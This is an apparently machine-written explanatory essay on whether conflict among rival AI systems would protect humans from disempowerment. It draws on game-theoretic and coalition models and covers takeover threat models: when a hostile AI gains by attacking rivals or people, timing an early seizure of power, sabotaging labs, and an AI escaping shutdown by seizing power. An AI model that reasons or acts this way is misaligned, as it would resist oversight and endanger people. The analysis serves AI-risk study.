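# Would conflict among AI systems protect people from disempowerment?

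## The question and what counts as disempowerment

In a hypothetical AI takeover, AI systems would seize so much power that people would lose control over their own lives, over the AI systems that rule them, or over the course of civilisation. This loss of control is human disempowerment. People disagree about how likely it is. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, ends *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) with ten claims that bear on the most radical version of the worry. He considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative.

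People who discuss AI takeover have often pictured one system that becomes more powerful than everything else. But several companies in at least two countries are now competing to build the most capable systems, and those systems may end up with different goals. Some people take comfort from this because they expect the systems to check one another, so that humans keep their power.

Conflict among AI systems could protect people in more than one way. An AI system that planned to seize power would risk other AI systems resisting or reporting it, since it could turn on them next if it won. Bales notes that where several AI systems compete for power, people might also ally with some of them against others, and the risk of facing such an alliance could persuade an AI system to trade with people instead of coercing them.

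The claim contains two predictions that need separate evidence. The first is that rivalry would stop AI systems from jointly taking power away from people. The second is that if AI systems had already taken over and then fought each other, people would regain some of that power. The first could be true and the second false. AI systems might distrust each other too much to carry out a joint takeover, but if they managed one, their later wars might do nothing for the people they had disempowered. The conquest of Peru suggests how that could happen. According to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the Spanish fought each other for a while after taking control of the Inca empire, but kept putting down local rebellions during that fighting.

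### Counting the parties

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations. The Hoover Institution describes a unipolar system as one in which a single superpower has nearly matchless military superiority, and a multipolar system as one with several great powers of roughly equal strength. The most influential use of these terms is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks?* explains that Waltz sorted international systems by how capabilities were spread among states, much as an economist sorts markets into monopolies and oligopolies. For AI, a unipolar world is one in which a single AI system or a single united group dominates, and a multipolar world is one in which several independent systems or groups hold comparable power.

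The usual dividing line between the two is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines this more strictly, saying that an AI system has such an advantage once it can effectively counter any move its opponents could make. A multipolar world can stop being multipolar if one party pulls far enough ahead or the parties merge.

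It is less obvious what should count as a party, because a company can run a million copies of one model at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat any amount of machinery that "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows" as a single AI. By that definition, copies that work towards the same end count as one AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts in much the same way. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that one to five companies, each running its best one to three models in a million copies, would amount to about ten minds. His ranges allow for anywhere from one to fifteen.

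The useful unit is therefore the AI faction, meaning one or more AI systems that act towards the same ends and compete with other such groups. Membership depends on shared ends rather than a shared origin. Two copies of one model could bargain fiercely for opposing clients and still act towards the same ends in the world at large. Further training could also change the copies' ends enough to make them rivals. Bales remarks that it is unclear how to count AI systems. This matters more here than for most purposes, because an argument from rivalry needs rivals, and a large number of AI systems may form very few factions.

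### Why many rulers need not include people

If there are several AI factions and none can defeat the rest, no AI system rules alone, but people may not rule either. Five factions could run the world together by treaty, or each could run its own territory, with people excluded in both cases. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith describes the danger as practically all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many.

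There could also be nobody in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For example, two factions could keep sabotaging each other's hold on a power grid, so that neither runs it and the households connected to it have no electricity.

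The inference is missing a condition, as Waltz's comparison with markets helps to show. Passengers benefit when airlines compete, even though they own no aircraft, because each airline wants their fares, but a person with no money gains nothing from a fare war. Rivalry among the strong can help the weak only if the weak have something the rivals want, can harm the rivals, or matter to at least one of them. Anyone who relies on competition among AI systems to protect people has to say which of these would be true, and for how long.

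### Three senses of disempowerment

Whether rivalry protects people also depends on what they stand to lose. Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the ability to take a broad range of actions. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the second kind, since money and technology are useful for almost any goal. One party can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients become healthier. So AI systems growing powerful does not by itself mean that people lose power. Something more has to happen, and Bales distinguishes three forms it could take.

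**Domination** is illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" excludes harmless power, such as that of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. An AI system would dominate a city's residents if it ran the police and the payment network, ordered residents to build data centres, and froze the accounts of those who refused.

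Some philosophers hold that an AI system able to control people in this way already dominates them, even if it never uses that ability. Bales thinks that if AI systems controlled crucial military and economic systems and had no need to consider human interests, they would plausibly dominate people in this weaker sense. He focuses mostly on whether AI systems would actively control people, which is harder to predict.

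**Incapacitation** is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. It can happen without any AI system telling people what to do. For example, if AI-run firms bought up all the farmland and water in a region to supply their factories, families there could be left without the means to live.

**Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there where people have no say. The definition concerns the influence of humans as a species, so humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator decided everything, even though that would be a disaster for everyone else.

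Bales admits that it is debatable whether the galactic case counts as disempowerment. He suspects that this verbal question is hard to separate from the question of how bad such an outcome would be. As a result, two people can agree on every prediction about what competing AI systems would do, yet one will call the result a success because people are safe and prosperous on Earth, while the other calls it a takeover.

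The risk of disempowerment also depends on the scope of the AI systems' goals. An AI system whose only goal is to give good advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to care who governs. One whose goal is to make money without limit of time or scale has a reason to take whatever it can get. But modest goals are not a complete safeguard when there are many AI systems. Bales points out that if a large number of them each took a little, together they could strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field.

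Rivalry could affect these three losses differently. If one of three equally strong factions began to conscript people, it would gain workers and perhaps soldiers, giving the other two cause for alarm. It might therefore be safest for all three to leave people alone. That would prevent active domination, but it wouldn't stop the factions from dividing the rest of the solar system among themselves, which is disenfranchisement.

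The same three factions might race each other for land and energy, each afraid of falling behind, and crowd people out without giving anyone orders. Rivalry would then have prevented domination but caused incapacitation. The reverse could also happen if a faction needed human labour to keep up with its competitors. It might feed and house its workers well while controlling everything they do.

Bales also raises a more hopeful possibility, that if some AI systems cared about human flourishing and others did not, those that cared might set up institutions that kept every system in the group from using power over people. This could remove even the kind of domination in which AI systems have power over people but don't use it. But people's safety would then depend on rules that AI systems had written, and people might have no say in changing them.

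He considers situations with many interacting AI systems only briefly, writing that evaluating them "would require a paper of its own". They complicate his argument, including his suggestion that AI systems of middling capability have the most reason to control people, because stronger AI systems might decide what happens to humans instead. His three senses help describe what people would lose, but predicting how rival AI systems would behave requires other sources.

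### Balance, collusion and promises

People who expect rivalry among AI systems to protect humans usually have in mind a balance of power, in which no party can overcome the others and so each has reason to hold back. States in this position form alliances, partly to further their own ambitions and partly to check their rivals. The definition covers only parties strong enough to affect the balance. AI factions could therefore maintain a stable balance, each safe from the others, while people remained at the mercy of them all.

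The opposing fear is collusion, in which AI systems act together against people's interests. They can collude openly, by agreeing on a plan, or tacitly, without communicating. For example, two AI systems that audit each other's accounts might both let thefts pass, each expecting the same favour in return. Plenty of cooperation among AI systems would be harmless, such as settling a disputed shipping bill. Collusion is possible even under a balance of power, because factions too evenly matched to gain from fighting have a motive to strike a deal, which could include dividing up what people own.

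Whether such deals would last depends heavily on the commitment problem, the inability to make a believable promise when one will later gain from breaking it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi lists it as one of the two main obstacles to bargains between fully rational parties; the other is that each side knows things it cannot safely reveal. Suppose two factions consider seizing human property and splitting it evenly, and both expect one of them to be twice as strong within a year. The weaker faction knows that nothing will hold its partner to an even split by then, so it may refuse the deal. This could save people from a joint takeover. But the same problem undermines people's own alliances, because a faction that promises them a share of power in return for help against a rival may have no reason to keep its word after it wins.

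Most of the best-known writers on the question accept that several AI systems might hold power at once, but they disagree about what would then happen to people. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer for humanity than unipolar ones. The economist Robin Hanson, in "Prefer Law to Values" (2009), relies on shared law to protect people. Assadi, who defended his view in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), expects AI systems that own property to respect human property. Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo, however, think that AI systems could settle matters among themselves without including people. In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI system make a deal at humanity's expense.

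## Whether several rival AI systems would coexist

Rival AI systems can hold one another back only if more than one of them survives. The first system able to seize power might disable all its competitors while they were still weak, and people would then face a single ruler with no rival to check it. To do this, the leading system would have to strike before the next one could protect itself.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this race in their lag-attack-defence model, which concerns AI systems that seek power, plan ahead and can improve themselves. The leading system would gain from removing any competitor that might later get in its way, and a system behind it that understood this would start building defences.

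### The race between attack and defence

The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time runs from when an AI system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Lag time is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time is how long an AI system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long it needs to plan and put up a defence. "Attack" here covers only actions that permanently disempower an opponent that has no defence in place.

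The simplest version makes eight assumptions:

- There are only two AI systems.
- The leader can attack or pursue other goals, the follower can defend or pursue other goals, and they cannot swap roles.
- The leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as they can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- An attack always works against an unfinished defence and never works against a finished one.
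- There is only one round.
- Each decides without knowing what the other has decided.
- They cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

The four times are T (takeoff), L (lag), A (attack) and D (defence), measured from the start of the leader's takeoff. The leader can strike at T + A. The follower starts L later, goes through the same takeoff and then builds its defence, so it is safe at L + T + D. The leader wins if T + A is less than L + T + D. T cancels out, so one AI system dominates if A is less than L + D.

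In this model, takeoff can last a week or ten years without changing the outcome, provided it lasts equally long for both competitors. Bostrom had argued that the shape of takeoff matters, because a process that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between competitors. A wider gap in ability changes nothing in this model, since an attack's success depends only on whether the defence is finished. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the gap would matter if an attack's chances depended on relative strength. The length of takeoff also matters if it differs between the two competitors. A follower whose takeoff lasts 20 days longer is in the same position as one that started 20 days later.

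Suppose the follower starts 60 days after the leader, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader can strike 6 days after its takeoff ends, when the follower is still 57 days away from having a defence, so one AI system dominates. If the lag is instead 15 days and an attack takes 30, while a defence still takes 3, the follower is safe 18 days after the leader's takeoff ends. That is 12 days before the leader could strike, so both survive.

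The rule favours the attacking leader because the follower has to make up for its late start. The leader wins if attacking is quicker than defending, however small the lag, or if it can complete its attack within the lag, however quick the defence. To show how large this advantage can be, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months while attacks and defences take days. With the odds they assign to that person, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%.

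They lean towards thinking attacks would be quicker, at least in computer security. An attacker needs only one hole the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. Heavy spending may shift the advantage back towards defence, because a rich enough defender can find most of the holes.

Evidence from 2026 shows how little time defenders can have. According to *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI's running record of AI systems that anyone can download, one such system used security fixes for the Firefox browser to find the flaws being repaired and build working attacks before users received the update. The system, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this for six releases at about $1,000 each.

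Defenders can use the same tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

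The model requires far more than any of these attacks. Breaking into a browser gives an attacker a foothold on one machine. Permanently disabling an AI system that runs in dozens of guarded data centres might take months, though nobody has a good estimate. If it did take months, a follower a few weeks behind could survive.

### When AI systems can choose whether to attack

An AI system that could attack might still decide not to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore stop assuming that AI systems behave automatically, and have each one weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a leader values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 40 and a failed attack at 10. It will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in three. If failure would bring ruinous retaliation, valued at -200, it will attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is better than 80%.

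If one AI system leads a rival, the leader would probably attack in most cases unless failure would be very damaging, because victory removes the risk that the follower will overtake it later. The follower would nearly always defend, because it could otherwise be permanently defeated. Allowing the follower to attack and the leader to defend changes little, because a follower that put its effort into attacking would have no defence if the leader struck while it was still preparing.

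Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AI system that might be behind faces a lower chance that an attack would succeed and a higher chance that a rival is already preparing to attack it, and both are reasons to build a defence instead. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AI systems ignorant of one another's abilities. That advice depends on their assumption that the rivals cannot bargain, since parties that can bargain often need good information to reach a deal.

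More rivals also make attack less attractive. A leader that wants to rule alone has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating all five would be 59%. The odds fall further if the rivals are built differently, because an attack designed for one may not work on another.

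Limiting everyone's resources could also help, even though it slows both attack and defence. In one of their examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the follower is safe after 126 (the 51-day lag plus 75 days to build the defence).

Encouraging more AI projects shortens the lag, but also makes it harder for people to agree not to build power-seeking AI systems, or to catch and disable the ones that exist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are therefore unsure that more projects would make people safer overall.

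The model also leaves out governments. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rival powers might attack first if they thought an attempt to put one AI system in charge would succeed. States with nuclear weapons can fight today, whereas an AI system in the model cannot fight until its takeoff is over. A leading AI system might hold back for fear of such an attack, or war might break out before any AI system was ready to rule.

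*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) explains how expecting a single winner affects developers' behavior. If one AI system will determine the whole future, and building it with good values takes extra work, the best plan seems to be to work on its values while racing to finish first, giving up only as much safety as the race demands. But developers can't easily judge how much that is when their competitors' progress is hidden, so those who believe in a single winner may give up more safety than they need to.

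### How far apart the developers are

Lag is the only quantity in the model with rough figures. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year, until February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

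The margin between leading systems can be tiny. ProPakistani reported that when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in 2026, it scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro was about 156 to 167, so a one-point lead is almost no evidence of which was more capable.

Models that anyone can download are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best closed models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In computer security, which matters more for an attack, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests.

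Even these small gaps could be long enough for the leader to defeat its rivals if attacks are fast. With a lag of seven weeks, a leader that needed a fortnight to attack would win more than a month before its rival caught up. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes an even closer race, with two companies each one month behind the leader. In that race, if a defence took 10 days, a follower would survive only if an attack took more than 40 days.

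Release gaps also may not match the model's lag time, which runs from the start of takeoff, because a developer might never release the AI system that takes off. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, a delay of about four months, which is as long as the average lag of downloadable models in Epoch's May figure. A company could hold back a far stronger AI system while its public products looked level with everyone else's, and a company that seemed to be behind could have an unreleased system as good as the leader's.

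Changes in which company has the best public model partly reflect release schedules. If two companies had equally capable internal models all year but released improved models in alternate months, the public lead would switch every month.

*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The data are imperfect, and some of the gap on private benchmarks may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

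A lag in months is also easy to mistake for the time needed to catch up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched a level that a closed model reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60, against GLM-5.2's 51. The 3.4 months is the age of the level GLM-5.2 matched, and catching up with the current leader could take much longer.

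Past gaps between AI companies may not last either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more competitors tend to narrow the gap between leader and follower, but that a sudden jump in ability could put the first company to achieve it far ahead of the others.

### Whether a crowd of AI systems would include allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want several AI systems to survive because they think people would be safer that way. They imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned, so people would have some advocates.

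Conflict among AI systems would protect people only if there were many systems. If each system had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, Kokotajlo's estimate of about ten systems would give a 65% chance that at least one is aligned. With five systems, the chance would be 41%.

The chances that each AI system is aligned may not be independent. Suppose every company trains its AI systems by the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method works. Then there is a 10% chance that all the systems are aligned and a 90% chance that none are, so a million of them are no safer than one. In practice the chances are probably partly correlated, since competing developers use broadly similar but not identical methods.

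Some companies partly copy a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In an April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI asked whether Chinese companies and makers of open models could keep up this way. If they can, they will lag less behind the leader, which helps several AI systems survive. But their models might also pick up the leader's flaws, which makes it less likely that any of them is an ally to people.

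More variety among AI systems would make their failures less likely to coincide. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that many different kinds of system would be harder to align with a single method, so variety could also lower the 10% itself.

A tenth of the AI systems may also have less than a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment could put extra constraints on an AI system and leave it slightly less capable. In their model, a system that developed more slowly for this reason would be more likely to fall to an attack before its defence was ready. The surviving systems might then include few or no allies.

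Even if the aligned minority survives at full strength, it is better for people than a single ruler only if a small share of power is enough to keep them safe. On average, aligned systems hold the same share of power under a single ruler with a 10% chance of being aligned as they do with a guaranteed 10% minority. If the other 90% could overrule the minority, people would have given up a 10% chance of safety and received almost nothing in return.

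Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein partly allow for this. They write that a critical mass of AI systems must be aligned, though they think people could have some influence as a junior partner in a coalition. They accept that long wars among AI systems could kill human bystanders. This might make a single gamble the better choice, but on balance they doubt it.

### Whether one hostile AI system would be enough to start a conflict

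Saklakov (2026) conjectures in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that a single AI system with something to gain from seizing power, or even nothing to lose, could destabilise all the others. It might set off an arms race or start a fight that drew them in.

The conjecture grows out of a model with one AI system and one human authority. The AI system receives a reward *r* at each step while it is running, and at each step there is a probability *p* that people shut it down for good. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor *γ*, which is close to 1 if it is patient. It can also seize power, paying a one-time cost *C* and giving up that step's reward, after which nobody can shut it down. The two choices are worth:

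- staying obedient: *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))
- seizing power: *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, obedience is worth about 50 rewards to the AI system, and seizing power is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the takeover. The AI system therefore gains from a takeover unless it loses more than about 49 rewards in the process. People who know this have a reason to shut it down first, so Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace unless seizing power would leave the AI system worse off than if it obeyed.

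He doesn't prove that this extends to several AI systems, and he leaves the full analysis to future work. The basic model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which rivals could change. If they cut the chance of success to one half, and failure means shutdown, then seizing power is worth 49.5 rewards before any cost, slightly less than obedience. The AI system would then have no reason to attack, even though its goals are as hostile as before.

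Similarly, Saklakov writes that strong institutional controls could make the losses from attempting a takeover too great or failure too likely. If rivalry had the same effect, his condition for peace could hold even among hostile AI systems. But it would have to hold for each of them, including any that was unusually patient or had just made a secret breakthrough.

Rivalry could also endanger people. Saklakov suggests that one of two misaligned AI systems might move against people first to get ahead of the other. He adds that even two aligned AI systems might fight if their goals differed slightly or they needed the same resources.

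### Attacks that come too early

A hostile AI system that fears its rivals may have to act before it is ready, which some people find reassuring. They assume that each hostile AI system wants the whole world for its own goal, so every new one threatens all the others, even if it is an update to the same product. If a developer changes an AI system's goals slightly in the next version, the old version gets nothing it wants if the new one wins. Quietly gathering strength for ten years then looks very risky, because stronger competitors keep arriving.

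A simple probability model shows when an AI system would do better to wait than to attack. Its overall chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity if it attacked now, divided by the number of contenders that would then remain, including itself, assuming that all are equally likely to win. If the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of contenders starts at one and grows by half every year, the overall chance rises by a third each year, so the AI system should wait. After between six and seven years it is certain to defeat humanity, and further delay only adds competitors.

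If the two growth rates are swapped, the overall odds fall by a quarter each year, and the best time to attack is immediately, when the chance of success is 1%. This is true whatever the starting figure. An AI system with one chance in a thousand should also attack at once, because its chances will only get worse. Weak AI systems that improve slowly would have the most reason to attack early, and people would probably see many failed attacks before one succeeded. That would give people time to improve their defences or stop building such AI systems. Rivals that reported one another's plots would provide further warnings.

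The argument has less force if takeoff is fast. An AI system that becomes overwhelmingly strong within weeks has few new rivals to worry about, so it can wait until it is sure of winning. Hostile AI systems might also share what they know and grow stronger together, or combine their goals in a compromise so that none faces a deadline. Sharing would be risky for AI systems that planned to destroy one another later, since each could gain by striking first.

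An AI system could also gain time by slowing its competitors down. It might sabotage other laboratories, or arrange for a rival to carry out an attack that killed a few thousand people. Frightened governments might then restrict new AI systems while leaving older ones that seemed safe in place. The AI system that arranged the attack would then benefit, even though the attack had warned the public about the danger of AI.

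Early attacks also depend on AI systems having extremely ambitious goals, since one with modest goals would have no reason to gamble on a 1% chance of ruling the world. A failed attack can still do terrible damage. People would have to recognise it as a warning of worse attacks and agree on a response while companies and governments were still competing to build the next AI system.

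## When strong parties combine against a weak one

Suppose several AI factions survive the race between attack and defence, and people are weaker than any of them. The factions could fight each other first, or they could join forces to remove people first. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied similar contests among individuals and states, and in some of these contests the weakest party does surprisingly well.

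The sociologist Theodore Caplow described the basic case in *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956). Three parties have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, so any two can overpower the third, and each wants to control as many of the others as possible. If the middle party allies with the strongest, it helps control the weakest but has to obey its ally. If it allies with the weakest, it controls both of the others. The weakest gains from joining either, so Caplow expected it to belong to whichever alliance formed. When the psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had students play a board game with these strengths in 1957, the two weaker players allied most often.

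The parties in Caplow's theory want only control, so the weakest loses nothing by helping to defeat the strongest. The weakest would have much less reason to join the alliance if its partner could destroy it afterwards.

### The three-person duel

In a three-person duel, or truel, each player tries to be the last one alive. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses a version in which the next shooter is picked at random and chooses a target. Suppose one AI faction always hits, another hits 80% of the time and people hit 50% of the time. Each does best to shoot at its more accurate opponent, so the AI factions shoot at each other and people shoot at the faction that never misses.

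People's chance of survival then works out as follows:

- The perfect shot has two opponents aiming at it, with a combined accuracy of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The other faction has only the perfect shot aiming at it, with an accuracy of 1. The perfect shot therefore dies first with probability 1.3 / 2.3, or about 57%.
- In that case people face the 80% shot alone. Each side's chance in a two-person duel is proportional to its accuracy, so people win with probability 0.5 / 1.3, or about 38%.
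- If the 80% shot dies first, people face the perfect shot and win with probability 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%.

Overall, the worse shots survive more often. People, the worst shots, survive 36% of the time, compared with 35% for the party that hits 80% of its shots and 29% for the party that never misses.

But people gain little from the second AI faction. They would have survived 33% of the time alone against the perfect shot, so the second faction adds only three percentage points. They survive more often than either faction mostly because the two factions do each other so much harm. If people hit only 5% of the time, they would survive about 5% of the time, with or without the second faction.

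The two AI factions would both do better if they agreed to shoot at people first. If people kept aiming at the perfect shot, its chance of survival would rise from 29% to 43%, the 80% shot's would rise from 35% to 48%, and people's would fall to 8.5%. Amengual and Toral's model doesn't allow such pacts, and on their figures one would be hard to keep because each faction could gain by cheating. If the perfect shot honoured the agreement, for example, the 80% shot could raise its own chance to 54% by shooting at its partner instead.

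With more players, the most accurate player has even more opponents aiming at it. When Amengual and Toral simulated contests among four players, the most accurate players tended to die first. In another version, the weakest of three players always shoots first, and it sometimes does best to miss on purpose, because the other two will then keep shooting at each other.

Only one player can survive a truel, however, so it cannot show whether several parties would reach a point where none dared attack another.

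### How a ruling coalition forms

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied how coalitions form in regimes like juntas, where no court or constitution can make members keep their promises. In their model, each party has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members'. A winning coalition can eliminate everyone outside it. The eliminated parties lose their power for good, and the survivors may then turn on one another.

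Two conditions decide which coalitions can rule:

- **Winning.** A coalition wins if it has more than half the power of all the parties still present.
- **Self-enforcing.** A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it could both win against the remaining members and be self-enforcing itself.

The second definition depends on which smaller coalitions are self-enforcing, so we start with the smallest. A single party is always self-enforcing, because it has no partners to turn on. A pair is self-enforcing only if the two are equally strong, because otherwise the stronger can eliminate the weaker. A trio is self-enforcing if no member is stronger than the other two together. Any two members could defeat the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because its partner could then eliminate it. A larger group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group that could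 defeat the rest.

A coalition is winning if it holds more than half of the parties' total power. The ruling coalition is the winning, self-enforcing coalition with the least total power. If no smaller coalition qualifies, the ruling coalition includes every party.

The least powerful eligible coalition rules because of how coalition members share what they win. In the simplest version, each party's share is its own power divided by the coalition's total power, so every party prefers weaker partners. A party with 20 units of power gets a third in a coalition whose total is 60, but only a quarter in one whose total is 80. The members of the least powerful eligible coalition therefore all prefer it, and together they have enough power to impose it.

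Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin reach the same answer with a bargaining game. The parties take turns, in random order, proposing a ruling coalition, and the proposed members vote with weights equal to their power. If the votes in favour exceed half the total power of the remaining parties, everyone outside the coalition is eliminated and the survivors start again. The game ends once every survivor has had a turn to propose and no further elimination has won enough support.

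### Two AI factions

The model applies to AI factions if we treat people as one more party. In each of the next four examples, the strengths add up to 100, so a coalition needs more than 50 to win.

Suppose people have 10 and two AI factions have 44 and 46. Neither faction can win alone. Together they have 90 and could easily eliminate people, but the stronger faction would then have 46 of the remaining 90, more than half, and could eliminate its partner at once. The weaker faction can foresee this, so it refuses to help.

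People also cannot safely join either faction, because their ally could turn on them after the other faction's defeat. With the weaker faction they would have a combined strength of 54, enough to defeat the stronger one, but the weaker faction would then outweigh them by 44 to 10. No alliance of two is stable, so all three parties survive. Even if the weaker faction has no interest in people's welfare, it protects them because the stronger faction would turn on it next once people were defeated.

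Now suppose people have 1 and the factions have 47 and 52. The strongest faction has more than half, so it removes everyone else without help. People and the weaker faction have a strong reason to unite, but together they have only 48.

With two factions, therefore, people survive if they have more power than the gap between the factions, however badly they would lose to either one in a one-on-one fight. They survive in the first example, where they have 10 and the gap is 2, but not in the second, where they have 1 and the gap is 5.

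This protection may not last if AI systems keep growing stronger. If both factions in the first example become six times as strong while people stay at 10, the factions have 264 and 276. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the gap has grown from 2 to 12. The stronger faction now has more than people and the weaker faction combined, and removes them both.

### Three AI factions

Suppose people have 9 and three factions have 24, 30 and 37. No party has more than half, and no pair is stable, so the ruling coalition must have at least three members. There are four possible trios:

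- People with 24 and 30 have 63. The strongest member has 30 and the other two have 33, so this trio is stable.
- People with 24 and 37 have 70. The strongest member has 37 and the other two have only 33, so it would take over.
- People with 30 and 37 have 76. The strongest member has 37 and the other two have 39, so this trio is stable.
- The three factions have 91. The strongest has 37 and the other two have 54, so this trio is stable too.

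People and the two weaker factions form the stable trio with the least power, so they eliminate the strongest faction. The two weaker factions have a combined power of 54, which is enough to defeat it without human help. But the faction with 24 would then be left alone with the faction with 30, so it needs people in the coalition to protect it after the victory.

People fare worse if their strength is 4 and the factions have 24, 32 and 40. Any trio that includes people is unstable, because one faction is stronger than its two partners combined. If people join the factions with 24 and 32, for example, the stronger faction has 32 and its partners have 28 together. The trio of factions is stable, because the strongest has 40 and the other two have 56 together. The factions eliminate people, and none of them can then safely turn on another.

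The two results differ because of the gaps between factions. In the first, people have 9 and the smallest gap is 6, so they can keep a pair of factions in balance. In the second, people have 4 and the smallest gap is 8, so they cannot. The factions do not need people because each pair already has a third faction to keep it in balance.

### How more rivals can end the protection

People with 4 units of power would be safe if there were two AI factions with 47 and 49. Dividing the same AI power among three factions with 24, 32 and 40 removes that protection.

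A newcomer can do the same without weakening anyone. If a small AI faction with 5 joins the first example, where people have 10 and the larger factions have 44 and 46, then the newcomer and the two large factions are stable, because the strongest has 46 and the other two together have 49. The three total 95, compared with 100 for the two large factions and people. The large factions still need a third party to keep the peace between them, but the newcomer takes a smaller share than people would, so they replace people with it.

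Adding rivals does not always have an effect in the same direction. In the table, people always have 10 and the factions split 90 fairly evenly.

| Strengths of the AI factions | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 44, 46 | Everyone |
| 29, 30, 31 | People and the factions with 29 and 30 |
| 21, 22, 23, 24 | People and the factions with 21 and 22 |
| 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | The factions with 16, 17 and 18 |
| 14.5, 14.7, 14.9, 15.1, 15.3, 15.5 | Everyone |

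With five factions, people and any two factions have a combined strength of at most 49, which is not enough to win. The three weakest factions have 51, so they can rule without people. Adding a sixth faction makes people safe again. Even the three strongest factions then have less than 46, so no three parties can win. Any larger coalition that leaves somebody out would contain three factions able to seize control of it afterwards, so its weaker members would be afraid to join.

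In a related result, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin prove that when parties have nearly equal power, a coalition is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). Someone who hoped to protect people by encouraging more AI projects would need to know how many factions would result and how strong each would be. Nobody can predict that precisely enough.

### When defence is easier than attack

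So far, a coalition has needed more than half the power to win. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also allow a higher threshold, which is one way to represent an advantage for defenders. This helps several AI factions survive, but it can also make them safe enough from each other that they no longer need people.

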